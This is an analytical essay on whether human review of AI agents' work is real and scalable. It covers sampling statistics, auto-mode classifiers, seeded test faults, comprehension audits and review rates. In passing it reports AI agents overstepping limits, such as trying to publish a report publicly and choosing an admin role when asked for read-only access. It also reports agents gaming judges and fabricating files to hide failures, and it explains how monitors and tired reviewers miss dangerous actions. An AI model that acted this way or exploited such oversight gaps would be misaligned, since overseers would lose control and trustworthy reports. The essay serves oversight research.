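Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with fresh effort, much of it human. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily more of one makes up for less of the other, at 0.25. At that value, people's effort is hard to replace. If AI increased the output of one stage without limit while people put in the same effort at the next, output at the next stage would rise by at most

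(1 − θ)<sup>−1/3</sup> times,

where θ is the percentage by which output there initially rises when the earlier stage produces 1% more. With θ at 0.5, unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. With θ at 0.9, it would slightly more than double it.

These limits are much tighter than 1/*s* because the model holds people's effort at the later stage fixed, whereas 1/*s* is the limit when they can move all their time into review. The model better fits a company whose engineers keep their old habits. The company that He and colleagues studied avoided the limit by letting code through without the human effort.

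The model assumes that unreviewed AI work is worth nothing, much as Catalini and colleagues do, so its fit with the data is not evidence that review limits the gain. Review by colleagues can't explain all of the shrinkage, because the gain had already fallen from 17.3 times to 2.5 times by the time developers opened pull requests. Some of that drop must come from developers checking the agent's work, but some may come from AI writing longer code.

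The fall from pull requests to releases has several possible causes. Somebody has to decide what to build next, agree it with colleagues and test it with users. A developer may also put three times as many changes into each release instead of releasing three times as often, and users would still get the extra work. The release figures also come from a smaller, unusual group, because the method could include only developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted the tool. Among Claude Code users, this group was about 2,800 people, compared with more than 17,000 for commits.

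Demand may be a limit as well. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. Developers had already released these apps, so slow code review can't explain why use didn't rise. Either the extra apps weren't very good or people were slow to find them.

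The 30% figure is best read as the combined effect of everything between writing code and releasing it. If review were the only obstacle, removing it could bring the gain in releases up towards the gain in pull requests. But if planning and demand matter too, companies that drop review would take on the risk for a much smaller gain. Comparing projects that require a second person's approval with projects where developers merge their own code would help separate the causes. If releases lag just as far behind pull requests in both groups, review is probably not the main cause.

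### Measuring the cost

Using the curve requires measured values of τ. A company could place known faults in pull requests, as with other seeded test cases, and ask reviewers to spend two, ten or thirty minutes on each, chosen at random. The results would show how quickly the catch rate rises with review time for that kind of work and where it levels off. The company would also have to record the good changes that reviewers wrongly rejected, and remove the faults before the code went live.

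Measuring the value of human review requires a different experiment. The company could again randomly assign its lower-risk changes, sending half through automated review only and half through automated review followed by careful human review. For at least a year, it would then have to trace every failure, security flaw and repair back to the change that caused it. Random assignment matters because if the company let only its safest changes skip human review, those changes would do well whether or not human review was useful.

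Suppose 1% of changes cause a serious incident after automated review alone, and careful human review cuts this to 0.7%. A company comparing the two would need about 14,700 changes in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could have filled both groups in a little over four months.

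With those results, a company could estimate whether careful review is worth the cost. If a review takes 20 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, it costs about $33. If reviewing every change this way prevented three incidents per 1,000 changes, it would pay for itself when the average incident cost more than about $11,000, ignoring the cost of delay. It would probably waste money at a company whose typical incident is a broken button, but could easily pay for itself at one that moves customers' money.

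Even a trial of this size would provide little evidence about the rarest failures. If one unreviewed change in 100,000 causes a catastrophe, a group of 14,700 such changes would most likely include no catastrophes, so the trial would greatly underestimate the average harm per incident.

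## Whether selective review and automatic checks can replace reviewing everything

Reviewing a million decisions for ten minutes each takes about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 80 people, while reviewing 300 of them takes 50 hours. If an organisation could learn enough from the 300, review time would limit its output far less, but it would have to accept the consequences of the 999,700 decisions that nobody examined.

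### What a random sample shows

If reviewers carefully examine 300 decisions chosen at random and find no bad ones, the organisation can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its decisions are bad. If the true share of bad decisions is *p*, the chance that all 300 are good is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. When *p* is 1%, that chance is 4.9%, and it is lower when *p* is higher.

To show that the error rate is below *p*, the organisation needs roughly 3 ÷ *p* clean reviews. That number doesn't depend on the total number of decisions, so 300 clean reviews support the same conclusion about 10,000 decisions or 10 million.

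| Error rate to rule out | Clean reviews needed | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |

Volume matters again if the organisation cares about the number of bad decisions and not just their share. An agency that will accept at most 100 bad decisions a year has to rule out an error rate above 1% if it makes 10,000 decisions, and above 0.01% if it makes a million. The reviews it needs rise from 300 to 30,000, in proportion to its output. Sampling therefore lets output grow faster than review only where people accept more mistakes as the work grows. A shop that doubles its sales expects twice as many returned goods, but few companies would accept twice as many leaks of customer data because their agents were twice as busy.

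The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad decision they see. If they catch 70%, a sample of 300 with no errors found rules out only an error rate above 1.4%. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, it rules out only a rate above 7.3%. Sampling saves time by reducing the number of reviews, but an organisation that also shortens each review loses the information that sampling is meant to provide.

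### Which decisions suit sampling

A 1% sample has a 1% chance of including a single catastrophic action. Even if people review the sampled actions before they run and recognise every bad one, they have a 99% chance of missing the catastrophe. To have a 95% chance of stopping it, they would have to review 95% of all actions.

Sampling works much better on mistakes that an agent repeats. With a 1% sample, the agent makes the same mistake 100 times on average by the time a reviewer sees it. The average doesn't depend on how common the mistake is, although a rarer one takes longer to appear in the sample. An organisation choosing a 1% sample should therefore ask whether it could tolerate a hundred such mistakes. If an agent files invoices under the wrong heading, a clerk who finds one can search for the others and correct them. If it emails medical records to the wrong patients, finding the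 pattern doesn't recover the records already sent.

An organisation should rely on sampling only for decisions that are reversible and frequent. If an agent makes only 40 decisions of some kind in a year, reviewing all 40 and finding no errors would still leave a true error rate of 7% plausible, and it would be simpler to review each one in advance.

Similarity matters because a sample is evidence only about the kinds of decision it contains. If 1% of an agent's actions are payments, a sample of 300 will include about three, and three good payments are almost no evidence about the rest. The organisation can review 300 actions of each type, but with ten types that takes 500 hours. It also has to start again when the developer changes the model, since the old sample covers only the previous version of the agent.

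Parole decisions show why all three conditions matter. They are frequent and fairly similar, but a prisoner who is wrongly denied parole cannot get back the extra months spent in prison.

Reid and colleagues would similarly let automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and have people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, new, uncertain or directed outside the organisation. Some of these labels are easier to apply than others. Software can recognise an external email address, but it may not recognise a situation as new, and Reid and colleagues note that language models often misstate their confidence.

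The same report advises organisations to leave some decisions to people, so that they stay engaged and keep their skills. An organisation could do this with its random sample by having the reviewer decide each case before seeing the agent's answer. The reviewer couldn't simply agree with the agent, and would get some of the practice that Bainbridge feared operators would lose.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

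People can also review less by approving larger pieces of work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. If the difference comes from closer attention, reviewing plans is an efficient use of time. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each 40-command plan could cover 1,440 commands in six hours, at 15 seconds per command.

However, bundling many decisions into one plan could produce the same gap. Suppose a person objects to 3% of individual decisions, however they are presented. The chance that they object to at least one decision in a plan containing 16 is 1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup>, or 39%. If this explains the gap, users pay no more attention to a plan than to a command.

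Refusing a plan is also less disruptive than refusing a command, because the agent hasn't started work yet. People may ask for plans mostly on difficult tasks, where they expect to disagree. Anthropic doesn't say whether it counts sending a plan back with a small addition as a rejection.

None of these explanations shows whether people who review plans stop dangerous actions. A dangerous action may not appear in the plan. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. A careful reviewer would have approved a plan to upload the report or set up the access, but auto mode stopped both dangerous actions.

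Plan review therefore works best when software also checks each step. The person decides what the agent should do, and the software compares each action with what the person approved. A written plan gives the software more to compare against than a short request does.

Reid and colleagues raise the possibility that risk assessors inside organisations could approve a general-purpose agent's plans as they arise. Assessors are used to approving a defined list of activities, but nobody can list in advance everything that such an agent might do. The report leaves open how well this would work.

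An experiment could separate the effects of attention and bundling. Researchers would hide the same dangerous step in a plan for some developers and show it to others as a single command, then compare how many in each group refused it. If far more of the plan reviewers refused it, the 39% would look like a sign of real scrutiny.

### When passing fewer requests might be safer

So far, selective review has saved time but made oversight somewhat less safe. It could be safer than full review, though, if each extra request makes people worse at judging the next one. Turan (2026) explores this possibility with a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*.

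Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A language model scored the risk of each from 0 to 100. Actions at or above a chosen threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the others ran automatically.

The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests, called the capacity. Each request after that lowers the chance of catching a bad action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

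| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions passed at the safest setting | Danger let through at that setting | Danger let through when everything is passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A dangerous action can get through because the software lets it run or because a tired reviewer approves it. Sending the reviewer more actions reduces the first kind of failure but increases the second. In all three cases, the reviewer did best when sent about two thirds to three quarters of the actions.

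Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it on people, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from this assumption. If the reviewer's chance of catching a bad action stayed the same all day, sending every action to the reviewer would always let through the least danger. In a separate calculation that treated the reviewer as perfect, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything to the reviewer, because Turan set the penalty for missing the worst actions at 50 times the penalty for a false alarm.

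Anthropic's testers caught less as their sessions went on, but their catch rate started at 17%, compared with 100% for Turan's reviewer. Real reviewers may therefore have much less attention to save.

The result also depends on the order in which requests arrive. If the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, adding routine ones at the end would do no harm, because the important decisions would already have been made. But an agent that is waiting for an answer usually can't hold its requests back to be sorted by risk.

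Two thirds of the test actions count as dangerous, a far larger share than most developers see. The dangerous actions include the 52 that only needed someone's approval. A tired reviewer who approves one of these may have made the right decision, but the simulation can count it as a failure. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to real systems, and Turan claims only that the safest setting falls short of passing everything.

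Turan also had a language model label the same 125 actions in three different roles. It labeled 45 of them safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic role. People may disagree less than the model's three roles did, but if they disagree at all, the catch rate depends partly on who decides which actions were bad. Two auditors could read the same random sample of 300 decisions and report different error rates.

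### What the automatic checkers have achieved

Every scheme for reviewing less leaves some decisions to software. In the real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity cutoff Anthropic tried.

Whether auto mode is safer may depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose developers run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions. Each flagged group would then contain 63 sessions with serious harm, and auto mode would be no safer. Anthropic hasn't published the number flagged in each mode. Session length could bias the comparison against auto mode, since its sessions probably run longer and give the agent more time to do damage. Auto mode might look better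 if harm were measured per hour of work.

The 2.4% may also leave out some harm, because the model that graded the sessions may make the classifier's usual mistake of concluding that the user had agreed. It would then record the harm as requested and not count it. Manual sessions haven't been through that classifier, so the same mistake would probably hide less of their harm. Anthropic could test this by having people grade a random sample of the sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

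Software has a clear advantage over people because a correction reaches every user, and nobody can retrain thousands of tired developers that quickly. However, any weakness that remains also affects every user. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and showed Anthropic the ones that got past auto mode. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the system it protects. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, auto mode then caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

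Anthropic applies the same approach to finished code. Its Code Review tool uses several AI agents to look for bugs in each pull request, check the suspected bugs and rank them by severity. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, 16% of the company's own pull requests received substantive comments before it adopted the tool, and 54% do now. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

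A review by the tool takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25, which isn't far below the $33 that 20 minutes of an engineer's time costs at $100 an hour. The company that He and colleagues studied would pay $105,000 to $175,000 a month to review its roughly 7,000 monthly pull requests. But the tool can review many changes at once without taking engineers away from other work.

The rise from 16% to 54% measures comments, so it can't show how many bugs the tool missed. Code Review finds something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. The small pull requests with no findings may have no bugs, or they may contain bugs that neither the tool nor a person noticed. The figure for incorrect findings is also incomplete, because an engineer can ignore a doubtful comment without marking it as incorrect.

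In one case, the tool flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login checks of a live service. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught it. This counts against choosing which changes to review by size, since a company that didn't review small changes would have released this one.

The tool doesn't approve pull requests, and Anthropic says approval is "still a human call". How much the human adds depends on what they read, which the approval itself doesn't show. Suppose a set of changes contains 20 serious bugs and the tool finds 14. A person who also reads the code and catches 40% of the other six will find two or three more, while a person who reads only the tool's comments will find none of them.

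### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can check proofs automatically, without relying on an AI model's judgement, by writing them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Lean's value became clear in October 2026, when OpenAI published far more mathematics than people could read.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model and withdrew three of them in less than a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

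At a week per manuscript, one mathematician would need about 15 years to read all of OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics papers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own field and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). But he is concerned about the more than half that lack a Lean proof, and expects some of them to contain errors that may be serious.

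The three withdrawals don't give an error rate, because mathematicians chose which papers to read by interest, not at random. If experts checked 60 randomly chosen unverified manuscripts and found them all sound, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the unverified manuscripts were wrong. Sampling suits this case fairly well because authors can withdraw a faulty paper, though they can't withdraw every paper that others have built on it.

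Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. OpenAI could then have released those results once they passed the automatic check and held back the others until people could examine them. Instead, it published everything together and promised corrections, which left its readers to find mistakes. It did warn that the unverified results could contain errors.

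noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) discusses what a Lean proof leaves for the reader to check. An author can add assumptions of their own or leave a step unfinished, and software can search for both. A person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it matches the claim.

Suppose a paper claims a result about every computer network of a certain type, but the formal version contains a condition that no network can meet. Lean will accept the proof, because any statement about all members of an empty group is true, but the paper's claim may still be false. The danger is greater when a model writes both the paper's argument and the formal version. The model itself put each argument into Lean for ten earlier results that OpenAI published in August, according to the announcement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major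 Open Mathematics Problems*.

Reading one statement is much faster than reading a long proof, so having a program check the proof does get around the limit on how much people can review. It works because mathematicians can say exactly what counts as correct. Most approvals have no such definition. A program can prove that a payment equals the invoice total, but nobody has a formal definition of what a user means by "clean up old branches".

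### Blind spots that two checkers share

Adding a second checker helps only if it catches some of what the first one misses. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of bad actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of bad actions get past both, but if they make exactly the same mistakes, 10% do, the same as with one checker. A company should therefore test the second checker on the bad actions the first one missed and measure what share it also misses.

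Language models tend to make the same mistakes because developers train them on similar text and by similar methods. Catalini and colleagues worry about this, as do Reid and colleagues, who add that a model used as a judge may be too ready to agree with the system it evaluates. Training an agent to satisfy a particular judge can make this worse, because the agent may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses and score higher without doing better work.

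Companies can reduce the overlap between an agent and its checker by using a model from another developer, giving the checker different information, or adding fixed rules. The proof checker Lean is the extreme case, since persuasive writing has no effect on it. Human reviewers don't automatically bring a fresh view either. Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands that auto mode allowed than of those it blocked, and a reviewer who reads only a model's summary can miss what it leaves out.

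Random sampling is a weak way to check an automatic classifier when bad actions are rare. Suppose agents make 10,000 requests a day, ten of them bad, and a classifier blocks 89% of the bad ones. About one bad action a day gets through. If people carefully review a random 300 of the allowed actions, they will find nothing wrong about 97% of the time, compared with 74% if the classifier blocked nothing at all. Reviewers can learn from the sample that bad actions are uncommon, but they can hardly tell a good classifier from a useless one, so the company needs seeded test cases for that.

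### What a checker cannot supply

Nobody has meaningful control over a decision that software approved and no one sampled for review. Someone may still control the policy by choosing which actions the agent may take, how many of those actions people will review, and when to shut the agent down. Control of the policy is probably enough for changes to a draft document. It is less satisfying to someone refused a loan by a bank that checks one refusal in a hundred, and European law would probably still treat the other 99 as solely automated decisions.

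The person who sets the policy also has to answer for it. Reid and colleagues consider treating an agent like an apprentice who earns more freedom through a good record, but point out that nobody can sanction an agent the way they could an apprentice. For a similar reason, major scientific publishers refuse to list language models as authors, and they hold the human authors responsible for what they submit.

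A checker also cannot decide whether an action is worth taking. Techno-Science notes that a Lean proof does not show that a result is new or that it matters. Similarly, a company's software can confirm that an order follows the purchasing rules, but someone still has to decide whether the company needs the goods.

### Comparing the alternatives fairly

Anthropic compared automatic checks with people clicking through prompts, while critics tend to compare them with people who review carefully. A useful experiment would give each arrangement the same number of reviewer hours and measure which one prevents more harm.

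Researchers could randomly assign teams to one of three arrangements. In the first, people would approve every action. In the second, a classifier would check the actions and people would see only those it blocked. The third would work like the second, except that people would also approve every irreversible action in advance and carefully review a random sample of the rest. The researchers would insert the same dangerous test actions into all three, without letting any take effect, and record how many each arrangement stopped, how many good actions it refused and how much work the teams finished.

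If the classifier alone stopped 89% of the test actions and the combined arrangement stopped 94%, the researchers would need about 485 test actions in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those actions should include the kinds of mistakes agents make while trying to follow instructions, because obvious attacks alone would make every arrangement look better than it is. Outside experts should decide beforehand which actions are bad, and the researchers should drop any the experts can't agree on.

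The teams that approve everything would also provide the curve that Turan had to assume. If it fell steeply from a high starting point, sending reviewers fewer requests could make the system safer as well as faster.

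## Whether a review can be shown to be real

An inspector checking a company's human oversight will usually find a name and a time recorded beside every approval. The inspector then has to work out which approvals followed a proper review. This is difficult because a record can make a reviewer look more or less careful than they were.

### Four measures and how each can mislead

| Measure | Why a careful reviewer can look bad | How a careless reviewer can look good |
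|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Nearly all the requests are fine | Refusing a few at random |
| Review time | The reviewer already knows the case | Leaving the file open while doing something else |
| Override rate | The machine is usually right | Changing recommendations without evidence |
| Catch rate on seeded test cases | The planted faults leave no visible sign | The planted faults are obvious, or colleagues have given warning |

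The inspector can learn more from how review time varies than from its average. A judge who spends three minutes on both a two-page affidavit and a twenty-page one probably isn't reading the longer one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers take longer as an agent's work becomes more complex, and whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same. A company could defeat both checks by keeping the approve button inactive for longer on longer files, because the log would then show the expected pattern even if reviewers hadn't read the files.

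A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret. The agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have given up. Mitchell and colleagues describe a third possibility, which arises when developers train models on people's approvals. Tired reviewers pass plans that are fluent and easy to skim, so the training rewards such plans, and later versions of the agent become harder to criticise without becoming better. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't show it happening in a deployed agent, though they cite research in which agents hid their own failures, for example by fabricating files.

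### Planting known faults

Seeded test cases come closest to measuring whether reviewers catch problems, because the inspector knows the right answer. Airports use a version called threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who report it see a message that the threat was artificial, and those who miss it are shown their mistake. This gives the airport a catch rate for each screener and gives screeners practice that real threats are too rare to provide.

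Airports can easily count how many inserted images their screeners report, but they can't as easily tell whether the images help screeners find real weapons, because nobody counts the weapons that get through. Inserted images should help by making targets more common, since people miss fewer targets when they see them often. But a few images may not be enough, because Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed many tools even when 2% of the pictures contained one. An airport could measure the benefit by sending undercover inspectors with test weapons through some lanes that use inserted images and some that don't.

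A few seeded cases are enough for an inspector who only wants to expose rubber-stamping. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of them and a careless one catches 10%. If the inspector plants ten cases and treats anyone who catches at least five as careful, each kind of reviewer has less than a 1% chance of being misclassified. Detecting smaller differences between reviewers can take hundreds of cases.

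The result of testing reviewers with planted faults depends on who chooses the cases, because a company that picks its own can pick obvious ones. Someone also has to stop each fault before it does any harm. That is easy for a command that has not been run, but harder for a faulty design that colleagues start to build on.

Managers can also make the measure less reliable. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once people treat it as a target. A reviewer whose bonus depends on finding canaries will learn what canaries look like, and may pay less attention to everything else.

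### How agents wear down the people who oversee them

A reviewer who fails these tests may once have been a good one. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than its user can read them, so the user relies on shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct if it passes its tests. The user also loses skill through lack of practice, as Bainbridge warned.

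*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised trials by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average. Because the developers were learning something new, the trials are more direct evidence for the fear that people will never acquire these skills than for the fear that experts will lose them.

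One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Their reply shows that the job is harder, but not that people can't learn it.

Their remedies fall into six groups, which include monitoring and training. One group is deliberate friction, which makes users think before approving. Users might have to record their own decision before seeing the agent's, say what evidence would change their mind, or choose between several options instead of accepting or rejecting one. Another remedy is rotation, in which people move between tasks or do the same task sometimes with AI and sometimes without. They also recommend separating roles, so that the person who approves the work doesn't benefit from its approval.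 A developer with a deadline can't meet this condition when approving their own agent's requests, so a colleague would have to do it, and the company would have to pay for the colleague's time.

Mitchell and colleagues did not test any of these remedies, and the evidence for them is uneven. Researchers have tested forms of friction on people, and early results suggest that users may dislike systems that reduce their over-reliance. For rotation, the paper cites a 1996 study of how people monitor automated systems when tasks move between person and machine. The case for separating roles rests more on argument, with some support from the 1993 flight simulator experiment, in which people with nothing else to do noticed failures very efficiently. Two of the monitoring ideas are new proposals. One is to track whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, and the other is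 to check whether an agent's writing style changes as its user tires. None of this shows how well the remedies would work on someone who approves an agent's actions for months.

### Asking the reviewer to explain

An inspector can also test reviewers by asking them to explain what they approved. Schulman's quiz would do this before each consequential action, with the AI as teacher. Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit", in which outside auditors do it after the work, for a sample of projects at leading AI laboratories.

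The auditors first choose a contribution, a piece of research or engineering that a person or team is responsible for, such as a change to how the laboratory trains its models. A contribution can include hundreds of commits or the work of hundreds of agents running at once, and whoever directed the agents and accepted their results answers for all of it. The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a jump in output with fewer review comments. They study the records before telling the team, then hold the meeting soon afterward so the team has little time to cram.

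The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last 90 minutes. The team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use an AI assistant to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. The auditors look for evidence that the team understood the work at the time of approval, and the team must disclose anything they have learned since.

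The depth of understanding that the auditors expect depends on the subject.

| Depth expected | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, and the process the team followed |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results |
| Limited understanding | The inner workings of the trained model and the root causes of its behaviour |

The lowest tier exists because researchers often can't explain why a trained model does what it does. For the other two tiers, at least one team member must be able to answer questions about each important point.

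The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important areas and sets a deadline for closing them. After a failure, the laboratory must pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the contribution until the team shows the auditors that it understands the work. If a unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything and the laboratory must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The laboratory may not discipline individuals for a failure, a rule meant partly to keep them out of Elish's moral crumple zone.

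Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case. A team has built software that compares many test runs and promotes the best version of a model. The team leader describes the design correctly, but when an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the leader says the software excludes it. In fact, the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a failed run could win. Nobody present knows whether that has ever happened, and the team fails the audit, although colleagues had reviewed all its pull requests in the normal time.

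The audit tests whether people understand their work, not whether the work is right. In a second invented case, an engineer dismisses a strange result as an outlier and admits under questioning that they had no good justification. The engineer still passes because they understood what they had done. A laboratory could therefore pass every audit and still release a dangerous system.

### Review rates in public AI projects

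Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that people were reviewing less. They compared pull requests from the first quarter of 2024 with those from the nine months to June 2026, using 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had submitted a formal review within eight weeks.

The researchers grouped 42 accounts as "fleet" accounts because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters studied. People who run many agents would produce such numbers, but the researchers defined the group by volume alone and did not check whether its members used AI. Thirteen of the accounts were already active in early 2024, before the agents the study could detect existed.

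| Share of merged pull requests with human review | Early 2024, by month | June 2026 | June 2026, repositories active in every quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet accounts | 44–55% | 19.8% | 43.6% |
| Other accounts, AI use detected | None detected | 71.2% | 75.2% |
| Other accounts, no AI use detected | 77–78% | 78.8% | 82.4% |

In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter (last column), people reviewed fleet accounts' work about as often as before. This suggests that most of the fall to 19.8% comes from fleet accounts submitting much more code to other projects, where people review little of it, rather than from reviewers losing interest.

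Unreviewed code still became more common. Fleet accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Across all accounts, the researchers' monthly counts imply that the share of merged pull requests with any human review fell from about 76% in early 2024 to about 68% in June 2026.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. On pull requests with no detected AI use, comments per thousand lines fell from 3.96 in early 2024 to 1.82 in June 2026. On those with detected AI use, the June figure was 1.44. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention. But the average pull request without detected AI use that a person reviewed also grew over that period, from about 370 lines to about 600, so comments per pull request fell by only a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10. The line counts include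 automatically generated files, which few reviewers would comment on.

The AI figures are also minimums, because many tools leave no trace in the record, so some of the pull requests in the bottom row probably contain AI-written code. The projects are public, and their practices may differ from those inside a commercial laboratory.

### What "leads" means at Anthropic

Laboratories publish much less about their own reviewing. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. The company used a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. More than 90% of the work was at or above the "collaborates" level, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and none was fully autonomous.

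Bodkin and colleagues quote a definition of the "leads" level in which the AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". A person can do all three without understanding the work. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to make a training run faster, and Claude rewrites the data-loading code. The run finishes sooner but uses too much memory, so the researcher asks for a correction, checks the run time and memory use, and approves the result. If the new code also drops some of the data without reporting it, the researcher has supervised, corrected and approved a change without knowing what it does.

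The 26% measures who does the work. A researcher who reads every line would also meet the definition, so the figure doesn't show how much work nobody understands. Bodkin and colleagues also include accounts from staff. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing, and Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. These individual accounts don't show how common the experience is.

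Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work also needs an outside check. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 records and had Claude examine how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

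Anthropic also reported how it monitors its agents, about 30,000 of which are working on its main internal platform at any moment. Software checks every action before it runs and blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and sends about 50 of them, or about one in 2,000, to people. This monitoring may stop dangerous actions, but it doesn't show whether the researchers who direct the agents understand what they approve.

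Outside evaluators working within the laboratories may soon be able to check whether reviews there are real. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has promised to let the evaluators test what its staff understand.

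### What audits cost and how they could become routine

Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried their method. They propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which they expect to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of staff time. These figures don't include training the auditors and giving them access.

The larger burden is the time people need to understand their work well enough to pass. If a laboratory completes 500 contributions a quarter and each takes its team 20 extra hours, the total is 10,000 hours a quarter, or the full-time work of about 20 people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint inside Anthropic, so a laboratory would notice the lost hours. But real review takes this time, and a laboratory can avoid spending it only if its staff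 approve work they don't understand.

A small number of audits can't filter out badly understood work. If 10% of contributions would fail an audit, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. But among 500 contributions, 50 would fail, and the auditors would find about two. The audits would have to work mainly by exposing a pattern and by giving every team a reason to prepare. Bodkin and colleagues cite some evidence for the second effect, a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

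The audits could also become rubber stamps. Teams would learn the usual questions, and auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access would have a reason to be lenient, since there are few leading laboratories to work for. Bodkin and colleagues propose short notice, unscripted follow-up questions, regular changes of auditor and a board to supervise the auditors. These measures should work better against rehearsed answers than against lenient auditors. Their strongest proposal is a law that prevents laboratories from choosing their own auditors, although Utah's judges are independent of the police and still approve most warrants within minutes.

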